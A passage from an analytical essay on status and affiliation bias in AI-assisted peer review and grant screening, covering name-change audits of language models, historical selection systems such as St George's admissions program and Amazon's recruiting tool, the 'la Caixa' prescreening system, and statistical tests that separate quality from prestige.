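GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher under the name of a leading male economist than with no name. That is larger than the gap between its ratings of papers from the top 25 journals and papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th. Gemma and Llama also favoured the famous names. Papers under unknown names scored about the same as papers with no name, so the models rewarded fame without penalising obscurity. All three models gave leading women a smaller bonus than leading men. Pataranutaporn and colleagues read this as a penalty for women, but the five men in the study may be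 better known than the five women.

Claude gave no clear bonus to famous economists, but like the other three models, it rated papers higher when they came from MIT or Harvard and lower when they came from Chulalongkorn University in Thailand. An audit that changes only the authors' names can therefore miss bias based on university.

### The rating a model states and the rating it implies

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested nine models on 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted. They made versions of each paper with an author at one of eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT and Tsinghua, or one of eight lower-ranked ones, such as the University of Lagos and Savannah State University. They then compared every high-ranked version of a paper with every low-ranked version of it.

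The team recorded two ratings. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The stated rating, which the paper calls the hard rating, is the whole number from 1 to 10 that the model actually writes. The implied or soft rating averages all ten numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\bar r = \sum_{r=1}^{10} r\,P(r)$$

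Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a rating of 7 and 40% to a 6 when the author is at MIT, but 55% and 45% when the author is at Lagos. It outputs a 7 both times, but the implied ratings are 6.60 and 6.55.

The table gives results for the accepted papers. The first three figures in each cell are the percentages of comparisons in which the high-ranked institution got the better rating, in which the low-ranked one did, and in which the two tied. The last figure, calculated from those three, is the high-ranked institution's percentage when ties are excluded.

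| Model | Stated rating | Implied rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 / 1.5 / 94.2; share 74% | 68.6 / 26.6 / 4.8; share 72% |
| Mistral Small | 14.0 / 5.5 / 80.5; share 72% | 65.3 / 29.8 / 4.9; share 69% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7 / 9.8 / 67.5; share 70% | 49.8 / 29.6 / 20.5; share 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 / 1.1 / 97.2; share 61% | 56.8 / 27.7 / 15.5; share 67% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8 / 9.4 / 77.8; share 58% | 53.0 / 44.1 / 2.9; share 55% |
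| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 / 6.2 / 78.5; share 71% | not available |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 / 7.4 / 67.4; share 77% | not available |

Ministral's stated ratings look almost neutral, but its implied ratings look heavily biased. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that alignment training, which adjusts a model's behaviour after its initial training, has hidden the models' preference without removing it.

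Rounding explains most of the difference without a concealed preference. A stated rating changes only if the affiliation moves the model from one whole number to another, while an implied rating changes with the slightest shift in probability. Implied ratings therefore break nearly all the ties, but high-ranked institutions win roughly the same share of untied comparisons by either measure. For Ministral, the share was 74% by one measure and 72% by the other. If alignment had concealed a stronger preference, the share should be clearly higher in the implied ratings, but for most of the models it is slightly lower. A proper test would require auditing the same model before and after alignment.

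The implied ratings are still useful because they can reveal a small bias that matters only near a cutoff or when someone ranks papers by the average of many runs. But a win counts the same whether the gap is 0.01 points or a whole point, so a 68.6% win rate doesn't mean the bias is large.

To test whether affiliations would change decisions, the team set a cutoff from ICLR's acceptance rate and compared each model's decision on a paper with an affiliation to its decision on the anonymous version. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 17.5% of papers went from accept to reject under a low-ranked institution and 10.3% under a high-ranked one. Another 10.3% went from reject to accept under a low-ranked institution and 16.7% under a high-ranked one. Many decisions changed whichever institution appeared, so only the differences of 6 or 7 points between low- and high-ranked institutions reflect prestige.

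A strong personal record affected some models more than a strong institution did. When the author had 100 leading publications instead of none, GPT-4o mini gave accepted papers from low-ranked institutions a higher stated rating in 52% of cases and never a lower one. Human reviewers also seem to respond more to fame than to affiliation.

Some reviews mentioned the affiliation. QwQ, a model that writes out its reasoning, wrote of one paper, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." In another review, it wrote that Savannah State "might not be a top institution, but that shouldn't affect the review". It gave that paper a 7 and the version from Tsinghua an 8. These are selected examples, and in a few others the model favored the lesser-known university.

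### Prestige, country and journal

Several of the lower-ranked universities in that audit are in Africa or Asia, and the authors' names matched the university's country, so part of the effect could be due to nationality. But nationality is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Savannah State, an American university, had the lowest win rate with five of the nine models.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, separated the effect of a university's prestige from that of its country with a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the factors it varies. The prestigious universities were MIT and, in a poorer country, the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM). The less prestigious ones were Framingham State in Massachusetts and the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. Four models scored candidates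 from 0 to 10 for purposes such as graduate admission, research jobs and business loans. Because the models scored profiles of people rather than manuscripts, the results are more relevant to hiring and grants than to peer review.

The effect of prestige is half of what the two prestigious universities gain over the other two:

$$\frac{(\text{MIT} + \text{UNAM}) - (\text{Framingham} + \text{Guayaquil})}{2} = 0.185$$

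The same calculation for country gives 0.126. Both effects are small but statistically significant. In the most direct comparison, UNAM against Framingham, the difference was only 0.058 points and could be zero, so the evidence that both factors matter is clearer than the evidence about which matters more. In a separate experiment, English, Spanish and Arabic names made no significant difference. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache credit alignment training with removing bias about names but not about institutions. This explanation fits the small effects of race in the *PNAS* audit, but again nobody compared the models before and after alignment.

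Their last experiment varied where the candidate had published. A paper in *Nature* raised the score by 1.94 points compared with one in *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*, a small journal that Leyva-Vázquez himself edits. MIT raised it by 0.34 compared with Guayaquil. The 1.94 points are probably not all bias, because *Nature* rejects most of what it receives, so a paper there is evidence about the candidate's record, though it also reflects any preference *Nature*'s editors gave to high-status authors. The two journals are also about as far apart in prestige as possible.

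### Audits that found no effect

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports no affiliation bias in five models that anyone can download. The team gave the models 200 papers on organ transplants, each with no affiliation or with the US National Institutes of Health or the Walter Reed Army Institute listed, and asked which quarter of the journal rankings each paper belonged in.

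The models chose the correct quarter only 25% to 35% of the time, when guessing would score 25%. They put most papers in the middle two quarters regardless of affiliation. Llama 3.3, for example, placed 139 to 148 of the 200 papers in the second quarter under all three conditions. The statistical test also treated the three versions of each paper as unrelated papers, which makes a small effect harder to detect. Finally, a well-known army research institute is a poor substitute for an obscure university.

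Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, also found that affiliation had almost no effect on the scores two open models gave to 165 ICLR 2026 submissions. Qwen2.5-VL's average scores were 7.43 with no author, 7.44 with a prestigious affiliation and 7.38 with an obscure one. Pixtral-Large's were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. The obscure universities were invented, so they had no reputation that could affect the scores. But when both models read only anonymous text, they gave about 7 out of 10 to everything, including papers that human reviewers had rated 3.4 on average, and they found only 12% of the errors Alharbi had planted.

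Reviewers that can hardly tell a good paper from a bad one may ignore the affiliation for the same reason that they ignore the paper's quality. Neither study is therefore good evidence that an evaluator able to judge quality would be fair. But a reviewer that judges quality poorly can still be biased. In the economics audit, Llama 3.3 was the model least sensitive to journal rank, yet it favoured famous economists.

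### Newer models

Most of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the evidence on later ones is mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest of the four models in the factorial experiments, had the largest prestige effect when MIT, UNAM, Framingham and Guayaquil were compared, at 0.244 points. Unlike the other models in the ICLR 2026 simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol did not favour prominent authors. *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) reports that invented CVs and famous names both shifted the scores of abstracts.

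Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, three models from late 2026. He had them score the writing in four of his own texts from 0 to 10 and changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". With 152 repeats of each combination, the Chen filename lowered Claude's and Gemini's scores by about 0.05 points and did not lower GPT's.

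Some effects on individual texts are larger than these averages. Gemini scored an answer to an economics exam question 0.24 points higher under the name "Chen" than under "Sergey", but scored a passage from a popular book 0.35 points lower. A second study with 90 AI-written texts found the same kind of variation. For Claude, less than a fifth of the variation due to labels was consistent from text to text. An audit that reports only an average can therefore miss that a model treats particular authors quite differently on particular papers. Popov's results show that such models still react to a name that has no bearing on the text, but not whether they have a status bias, because he did not vary the author's institution or reputation.

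### Prompted models and trained evaluators

The researchers in all these audits prompted general-purpose models and did not train them on selection records. Their results therefore reflect general training, which includes web pages, articles and later work on a model's behaviour. An evaluator trained on outcomes starts from this general training, and the further training could strengthen or weaken its response to names.

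None of the audits compared a model before and after training on publication outcomes, so they offer no direct evidence on which happens. The comparison would be simple. With $S_0$ for the original model's scores and $S_1$ for the trained model's, both put on a common scale, the change due to training is

$$\bigl[S_1(t,a_{\text{high}}) - S_1(t,a_{\text{low}})\bigr] - \bigl[S_0(t,a_{\text{high}}) - S_0(t,a_{\text{low}})\bigr]$$

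If the training data included names and the gatekeepers favoured well-known authors, substituting a better-known name should raise the score, because using names would help the model match the recorded decisions. The direction is harder to guess for a model trained without names. Nothing in its training would reward a response to affiliations, but if it learned to favour the prose of leading departments, it might also respond more to those departments' names when later shown them.

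Name-blind evaluators, such as those of Gong and colleagues and of Konan and colleagues, would pass a name-change audit because they never see the author's name. Passing would not show whether they pick up bias through the text, so that needs other tests.

Even without a byline, an AI reviewer may be able to identify who wrote a well-publicised paper. Before the *PNAS* audit began, GPT-4o-mini correctly named who wrote six of the ten articles with the bylines removed. Drafts and news coverage had reached its training data before the articles came out. Howell and colleagues had to reword titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognised the articles. A name-change audit could miss this prior exposure, because the model may identify the real author under every false name.

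Withholding authors' names is still the obvious precaution, and it is easier with a model than with a human referee. An editor can check exactly what text the model receives, but a referee may already know who wrote the paper from hearing a talk on it.

### Is it irrational to use the affiliation?

One could defend a model that uses affiliations. No reviewer can check everything in a paper, and if work from one university is usually more reliable, the university's name is evidence about the parts the reviewer can't check.

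Suppose half of the submissions from university A are good and a fifth of those from university B are. A reviewer reads a paper and judges that a good paper would be four times as likely as a weak one to contain this text. By Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence, the paper has an 80% chance of being good if it comes from A and a 50% chance if it comes from B. A rational reviewer would therefore score the same text differently depending on the affiliation. If a more careful reading made the evidence ten times stronger, the chances would be 98% and 91%, so the affiliation would matter less.

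Similarly, in the factorial experiments, MIT's advantage over Guayaquil was 0.53 points when the candidate had published in the obscure journal and 0.15 points when the candidate had published in *Nature*. This is consistent with the models relying more on the university when other evidence was weak, though the high scores for *Nature* may also have left less room for a difference.

Howell and colleagues reply that the manuscripts in an audit are identical, so prestige carries no information about the work. That is true of their experiment, because they assigned the universities at random, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, since a reviewer who sees one paper can't know that its affiliation is random. They also respond to the argument that an editor with few places might wait for a stronger paper from a famous laboratory, by pointing out that the model judged each paper alone, with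 no limit on places.

Their definition of bias gives them a better answer. Peer review is supposed to be impartial, which means applying the same criteria to every submission. A journal that asks for a judgment of a paper's quality is not asking about the track record of the author's colleagues. In the example, a good paper from university B loses 30 points because other people there wrote weak ones. Soft information differs because it concerns the particular author or project, whereas an affiliation supplies only a group average. A model's score may also go to an editor who can see the affiliation and takes it into account, so the same evidence would count twice.

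The defence also requires the model's estimates about universities to be accurate. Howell and colleagues checked this by having a related model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 CVs for their invented authors. It gave tenure, a permanent post, far more often to people at the famous universities, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive ones. It gave tenure to 31% of women and 55% of men, compared with 41% and 54% nationally. GPT-4.1-nano did not judge the papers, and a model may write a stereotyped CV without using the stereotype to judge a paper. Still, anyone defending the use of affiliations as sound inference would need to show that the judging model's estimates are accurate, and those of the related model were not.

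Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache consider some use of a candidate's university partly justified in hiring and scholarship decisions, which concern the person's future work, but unjustified in lending. A reviewer of a finished manuscript has less excuse than an employer to consider the author's university, because the reviewer can read the work itself.

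## Selection systems trained on past decisions in practice

The models in the name audits were not trained on any institution's decisions. Some institutions have built systems trained on such decisions, and have used them on real applicants or tested them for that purpose. For each system, this section describes what the labels were, how the builders checked it, what it had learned, and who discovered this.

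### A London medical school

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program to do the first sift of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school turned down about three quarters of its applicants on the written form alone, and about 70% of those it interviewed got an offer, so the first sift largely determined who got in. Franglen wanted to save time and hoped the program would treat applicants more consistently than he and his colleagues did.

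The labels were the assessors' own choices. Franglen studied how they graded the forms, wrote rules that imitated them, and adjusted the rules until the results matched. Training now automates this process. In 1979 the program and the assessors both graded that year's applicants and agreed 90% to 95% of the time. The school's administrators took this as proof that the program could replace the assessors. By 1982 it was doing all of the initial selection, according to *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 *British Medical Journal* editorial.

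The program had copied the assessors' discrimination. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. As many as 60 of the roughly 2,000 applicants each year may have missed out on an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

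An agreement rate of 90% to 95% is too coarse to reveal discrimination on this scale. Suppose the program had wrongly denied interviews to 60 applicants, given those interviews to 60 others, and made no other mistakes. It would have been wrong about 120 of 2,000 applicants, or 6%, and would have agreed with a fair panel 94% of the time. The real panel was not fair, so copying its prejudices could only have raised the program's agreement with it.

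Within a few years, some staff became concerned about the lack of diversity among successful applicants. They reviewed the program and found the rules about names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that the rules would make only a marginal difference and came from past admissions data, which was true but did not justify them. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that enforced the law against racial discrimination. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination but served no formal notice. The school tried to trace the people affected and offered places to three of them.

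The program had not added any new bias, as the editorial points out, and St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. St George's differed in that investigators could open the program and read the penalties. They could not have done this with a panel of assessors, and it would be nearly as hard with a modern language model, which has no line of code that deducts 15 points.

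The commission also recommended that the application form ask about racial origin. Without that question, the assessors and the program had still inferred applicants' origin, but nobody could compare acceptance rates between groups.

### Telltale words at Amazon and the University of Texas

Amazon's recruiting tool is probably the best-known later case. Most of what the public knows about it comes from an October 2018 Reuters report by Jeffrey Dastin, who relied on five people familiar with the project. Amazon started building the tool in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. It trained the tool on résumés it had received over ten years, mostly from men. Reuters did not specify which outcome served as the label.

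By 2015 Amazon had noticed that its recruiting tool was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on men's résumés. Engineers neutralised the terms they had found but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate through others. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but people who spoke to Reuters said recruiters had looked at its recommendations without relying on them alone.

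The Amazon case is a clear example of the text channel, with gender in place of status. The applicant's sex did not have to be an input, because ordinary words revealed it. The case is weaker evidence than the St George's case, since Amazon published no data and no outside investigator examined the models.

From 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a system called GRADE to help choose doctoral students. Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen, who built it, published a description. GRADE was trained on the admissions committee's past decisions, and its inputs included grades, test scores, the applicant's previous university and the wording of recommendation letters. It predicted how likely the committee was to admit each applicant, so that reviewers could spend most of their time on borderline cases. Over two admissions seasons, it cut the time spent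 on reviews by at least 74%.

Waters and Miikkulainen also reported that the system had learned to associate words such as "best", "award" and "research" in letters with admission, and "good", "class" and "programming" with rejection. Some of this is reasonable, because a letter about research is better evidence of an applicant's promise as a researcher than one about coursework. But professors who rarely write to American doctoral programmes may not know, as frequent writers do, that "good" is faint praise. Their students could lose out to applicants whose professors thought no more highly of them.

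GRADE's reviewers saw its score before making their own decisions, which weakens any later check of whether the two agree. If reviewers tend to follow the score, agreement rises and the system looks more accurate. Their decisions also become less independent as labels for the next version. In late 2020, after the system drew criticism online, the university said the department had stopped using it because it had become difficult to maintain. Nobody has published a test of whether GRADE treated equally able applicants from different universities differently.

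### Grading research for the UK government

In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels grade research from every UK university, and the results determine how much public funding each university receives. Mike Thelwall and colleagues tested whether machine learning could do some of the grading. They took the panels' provisional grades for 84,966 journal articles from the 2021 exercise and reduced the grades to three levels. Their models used citation counts, the authors' publication records, the journal's citation rate, and words from the title and abstract.

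When the team trained the models on half the articles in each subject, the best result was 72% accuracy. The models worked best in medicine, the physical sciences and economics. In most of the social sciences, engineering, mathematics and the humanities, they did little or no better than a program that always gave the most common grade. Accuracy rose when the team kept only the highest-confidence predictions, but this left many articles without a grade.

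The team also calculated what would happen to each university's average if predictions replaced the panels' grades. Even where the models were fairly accurate, some averages moved by more than a trivial amount, especially for small submissions. In most subjects, the models tended to *lower* the results of larger and higher-scoring universities. That may seem surprising for models that could see citations and publication records, but simple arithmetic can produce it. Suppose the panels give the top grade to 60 of 100 articles from one university and 20 of 100 from another, and a model gets a fifth of each kind wrong:

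| | University A | University B |
|---|---|---|
| Top grades from the panel | 60 | 20 |
| Top grades the model keeps | 48 | 16 |
| Lower grades the model raises to the top | 8 | 16 |
| Top grades from the model | 56 | 32 |

The gap shrinks from 40 articles to 24. In the earlier example of 1,000 papers, the gap grew because the model's mistakes depended on a cue to the author's standing. Here the mistakes are equally common at both universities, so they move both counts towards the middle.

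The smaller gap is not necessarily fairer. REF panels can see who wrote an article, so their grades may be raised by the authors' status, and a model that lowers the leading universities' results could be removing some of that effect. It could equally be missing excellent work. We can't determine which by comparing the model's results with the panels' grades. The team did find the shifts in a trial, before they could affect any university's funding.

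### Screening grant proposals at "la Caixa"

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona, one of southern Europe's largest charities, has used an AI system since 2023 to screen proposals to its main biomedical programme before peer review. The programme awards up to €1 million per project. In 2025 the AI system flagged 122 of 714 applications as unlikely to succeed, according to Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. Human reviewers reinstated 46 of them. CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call* (2025) confirms that the foundation removed the other 76, sent the remaining 638 applications for full review and funded 34 of them.

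*AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the foundation trained three language models on the text of past proposals, labelled by their peer-review scores on a scale from 1 to 8. In 2023 a score below 5.54 put a proposal in the bottom class. The system flags a new proposal only if all three models independently place it in that class. Two people who have served on earlier selection committees then look at the proposal, and if either has a reasonable doubt, it goes to full review.

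The models do not see personal data or the name of the applicant's institution. According to *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook for research funders by Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues (2025), the foundation also leaves out the section on the team's research background. However, the reviewers who gave the scores were asked to judge the team's abilities as well as the project, so part of each label reflects the team. The models can predict that part only from signs in the scientific text. If strong teams write in a recognisable way, training rewards the models for detecting that style.

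The foundation checked the system more carefully than the medical school had. In 2022 it ran the models alongside a normal round, so that every proposal they flagged also received a full review. The models flagged 116 of 546 proposals, and the two-person check would have reinstated 30 of these. Of the 86 that the new process would have rejected, the foundation funded one. At the programme's success rate of around 5%, a random 86 would have included about four funded proposals, so the screen did better than chance, but a difference of about three projects is weak evidence.

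The reinstated proposals provide more:

| Round | Submitted | Flagged | Reinstated | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

None of the 30 proposals reinstated in 2022 reached the interview stage. One of the 35 from 2023 did, but the foundation did not fund it. About 80 proposals reach interview in a typical round, so around ten of 65 ordinary proposals should have done so. The models are evidently good at predicting which proposals the foundation's reviewers will dislike. But as at St George's, the verdicts used to check the system came from the same selection process as the labels, so agreement with them proves little about quality.

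The winning project that the 2022 process would have rejected was unlike those the programme usually funds. Its full reviews were mixed, because some reviewers thought its impact would be too local. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues acknowledge that the models may flag proposals for being unusually innovative or for using different language from past winners, and they rely on human checkers to keep such proposals from being rejected. Both checkers agreed with the models about this project.

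The checkers also made a mistake unrelated to the models. The foundation had mixed 13 unflagged proposals into the pile, and the two people who checked one of these would have rejected it too, although it later won funding. A quick reading by people who know what usually succeeds does little to protect unusual work. The checkers also knew that most of the proposals they were reading had been flagged, and several worried that this would influence them.

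### What the foundation can still find out

Since 2023, proposals that both checkers reject have received no full review, so the foundation no longer learns whether they would have won. *Funding by Algorithm* describes each confirmed rejection as a "win" for the system, because it saves further work. By that measure, wrongly rejecting an excellent proposal also counts as a win. Sending a random sample of the rejected proposals to full review would reveal such errors.

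The rejections may also affect later versions of the system. The foundation retrains its models every year on the latest scores, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect proposals removed by the screen to be counted in the bottom class, even though they have no score. If the models wrongly reject a certain kind of proposal and the checkers agree, next year's models will be trained on more examples of that kind labelled as bad.

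Before the trial, the foundation checked its past human reviews for gender and geographic bias and found no evidence of either. This tested the labels but not the models. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues recommend asking whether the screen flags a disproportionate share of proposals led by women, but they do not report whether it does.

The foundation's published results allow a rough check. The table combines the 2025 figures with those in CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call* (2024 and 2026).

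| Round | Women: removed before review | Men: removed before review | Women: reviewed, then interviewed | Men: reviewed, then interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 16 of 236 (6.8%) | 29 of 338 (8.6%) | 34 of 220 (15.5%) | 55 of 309 (17.8%) |
| 2025 | 38 of 316 (12.0%) | 37 of 395 (9.4%) | 33 of 278 (11.9%) | 58 of 358 (16.2%) |
| 2026 | 39 of 351 (11.1%) | 38 of 442 (8.6%) | 31 of 312 (9.9%) | 58 of 404 (14.4%) |
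| Total | 93 of 903 (10.3%) | 104 of 1,175 (8.9%) | 98 of 810 (12.1%) | 171 of 1,071 (16.0%) |

All the removals followed an AI flag, except for four proposals with formal defects in 2024. The removals include one proposal that the applicant withdrew in 2026 after it was flagged. Over the three rounds, the screen removed a slightly larger share of women's proposals than men's, but the gap of 1.4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 2.6, so it could easily be chance. These figures combine the models' flags with the checkers' decisions, so an effect of one could hide an opposite effect of the other.

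At the next stage, where human reviewers' scores decide who gets an interview, the gap is 3.9 points, with a margin of error of about 3.1. Bias may not be the cause. For example, each subject area has about 18 interview places regardless of how many people apply, so women would do worse if they were more likely than men to work in areas with many applicants. But the reviewers' scores are also the labels for the next year's models, so those models will be trained on the gap whatever its cause. The foundation's study of past reviews was done too early to cover these rounds.

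The 2025 results page gives success rates of 4.7% for women and 5.0% for men, but these are the previous year's figures. The page's counts give 2.5% for women (8 grants from 316 proposals) and 6.6% for men (26 from 395), so for anyone repeating this check, it is more reliable to calculate the rates from the counts.

Applicants can opt out of the screening, but when Carbonell Cortés and colleagues wrote their paper, applicants it rejected could not appeal, which the paper calls its major point of concern. Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz (2025) report in *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* that the foundation has since planned a project to explain the algorithm's decisions and give the public access to it. Public access would let outsiders submit the same proposal in different styles and see which versions the algorithm flags. It would also let applicants polish their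 text until it passes, which would favour those with the time and help to do so.

### Rejection without a human reader

"La Caixa" keeps people in the process partly because European data-protection law gives individuals a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by a machine. By contrast, in 2026 CRANE, a British network supported by the national funder UK Research and Innovation, used AI to reject half of the proposals in a cybersecurity funding call before any person had read them (Times Higher Education, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). After academics protested, CRANE promised to reassess all the applications (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed*, 2026).

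In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) had six freely downloadable models score 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. The best model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.19 with individual reviewers, not far below the 0.24 between reviewers. It was only 0.14 with individual members of the final funding panels, compared with 0.38 between panel members.

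Yusuf suggests that such scores might help to identify the weakest proposals for early rejection. Rejecting half of all proposals would be riskier. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 means that about 28% of the proposals in the reviewers' top 5% would fall in the model's bottom half. CRANE's tool may have been more accurate. CRANE's reassessment could provide a rare measurement of its accuracy, because people will now read proposals that an AI had already rejected. The result will be most informative if those readers don't know which proposals the AI rejected.

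## Tests that can separate quality from status in a trained evaluator

CRANE's reassessment will compare an AI's rejections with fresh human judgements. An evaluator trained on past outcomes needs this kind of check, because its agreement with the record doesn't show whether it is tracking quality or status. Name-change audits, such as the one by Howell and colleagues, don't help with evaluators that never see names. The table lists seven tests that could help. Researchers developed most of them for medicine, lending, policing and hiring, so using them on papers is largely a proposal.

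| Test | Result if the evaluator learned quality | Result if it learned status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare scores with an independent measure of quality | Equally good papers get equal scores | Well-known authors score higher at equal quality | The measure may be noisy or share the bias |
| Compare the quality of accepted papers | Similar in both groups | Unknown authors' accepted papers are better | Averages hide the borderline cases |
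| Train on decisions made with names, test on blind ones | Scores fit the blind decisions for both groups | Scores are too high for well-known authors | Blind reviewers may reward elite prose too |
| Review a random sample of rejected papers | The evaluator missed few good papers in either group | It missed more good papers by unknown authors | Good reviews are expensive |
| Remove status information from the model and rescore | Scores barely change | The gap between groups shrinks | Removal can also erase quality |
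| Rewrite the style and keep the content | Scores stay the same | An elite style raises scores | Rewriting may improve the paper |
| Work out how far errors could change the result | Small errors could explain any gap | The gap survives all plausible errors | The range is often too wide to help |

### A measure of quality from outside the record

The best-known example is the commercial tool, mentioned earlier, that picks patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The tool did not use race, and it looked fair when judged by the costs it predicted. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

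The team then compared the scores with the patients' health. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Replacing healthier white patients above that score with sicker Black patients below it would have raised the Black share of enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This gap could have appeared even without the cost label, because Black patients in the sample were sicker on average, with 1.90 chronic illnesses against 1.20 for white patients. An unbiased but imprecise score would miss part of this difference, so it would also leave Black patients sicker than white patients with the same score. Two other results do suggest that the label contributed. Among patients with the same number of illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. And when the team trained new models on the same data,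 Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group with a cost label and 26.7% with an illness label.

For papers, the quality measure least affected by an author's standing is replication, in which other researchers repeat the study to see whether the result holds. But replication is slow, doesn't apply to theoretical work, and can't show whether a finding matters. Checking proofs, code and statistics for errors takes less work, but it also measures only correctness, and most submitted papers are correct. New reviewers who don't know who wrote the paper or whether it was originally accepted can rate its importance as well. But they may like the prose style of elite authors as much as the original referees did, in which case their ratings would also include part of the status premium.

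Noise can also mislead, and its effect depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose elite papers are 10 points better on average, and only half of the variation in scores within each group reflects quality. By the formula used for Li's favouritism estimate, the expected quality of elite papers exceeds that of other papers with the same score by $\Delta - \rho K$, where $K$ is the gap in average scores. If the evaluator gives no bonus for status, this difference is $10 - 0.5 \times 10 = 5$ points, so the evaluator looks biased against elite papers even though it is fair. If it gives them a 10-point bonus, the difference is $10 - 0.5 \times 20 = 0$, so it looks fair even though it is biased.

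Comparing scores at equal measured quality has the opposite problem, because it makes a fair evaluator appear to favour the elite. This problem may have inflated the WSDM estimates. Collecting several independent ratings per paper helps, because the agreement between them can be used to estimate the noise, and averaging them reduces it. If reviewers agreed only as well as the blind reviewers at WSDM did, about 71% of the variation in an average of four ratings would be shared signal, rising to about 86% with ten ratings.

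### Comparing the papers that got in

An *outcome test* needs no ratings of rejected work. Simcoe and Waguespack took the method from Becker. If a journal sets a higher bar for unknown authors, their accepted papers should be better than those by well-known authors.

The outcome test gives the wrong answer in the earlier example of 1,000 papers. The journal gave elite authors a premium of 20 percentage points, yet 75.0% of its accepted elite papers were good, compared with 72.7% of other accepted papers. The test would therefore suggest that the journal was slightly harder on elite authors. This happens because 60% of elite submissions were good, compared with only 40% of the rest, and this difference raised the quality of the accepted elite papers by more than the premium lowered it.

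In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) use police searches to explain the general problem. Suppose each white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and each Black driver either a 1% or a 50% chance. Police who search everyone with at least a 10% chance treat both groups alike. But 75% of their searches of white drivers succeed and only 50% of their searches of Black drivers, which looks like bias against Black drivers. As in Simcoe and Waguespack's study, the averages don't show what happens in borderline cases.

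Simoiu and colleagues also construct two situations that have the same search rates and success rates, but in which the police are biased against opposite groups. It is therefore impossible to determine from those rates alone which group the police are biased against.

Adding the acceptance rates still helps under some conditions. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) presents a test that detects discrimination only when a group has both a lower acceptance rate and a higher success rate. Gaebler and Goel prove that this combined test is right if, roughly speaking, the gatekeeper finds the two groups about equally hard to judge. In the example, the journal accepted 22% of papers from outside the elite and 48% of elite papers, but the outsiders' accepted papers were not better, so the test does not detect discrimination. The harsher version of the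 journal accepted only 9% of outsiders' papers, and 87% of those were good. The test detects the bias in that version because the two comparisons agree.

The condition is doubtful for connections, because an editor with soft information can judge a colleague's paper more accurately than a stranger's.

Both tests can also miss a bias in the evaluator itself. The name-blind evaluator that combined quality with a style cue accepted only good papers, so its success rate was 100% in both groups, but it rejected 80% of the good papers from outside the elite.

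### Training with names and testing without

The comparison suggested earlier for the *American Economic Review*, between an evaluator trained on decisions made with names and a second trained on blind decisions, needs no new ratings. Both should score anonymised papers from the blind years that neither has seen before. If reviewers rewarded quality equally in both periods, the label equation gives the difference between the two scores for a text $t$:

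$$(a_{\text{named}} - a_{\text{blind}}) + (\pi_{\text{named}} - \pi_{\text{blind}})\,P(s=1\mid t)$$

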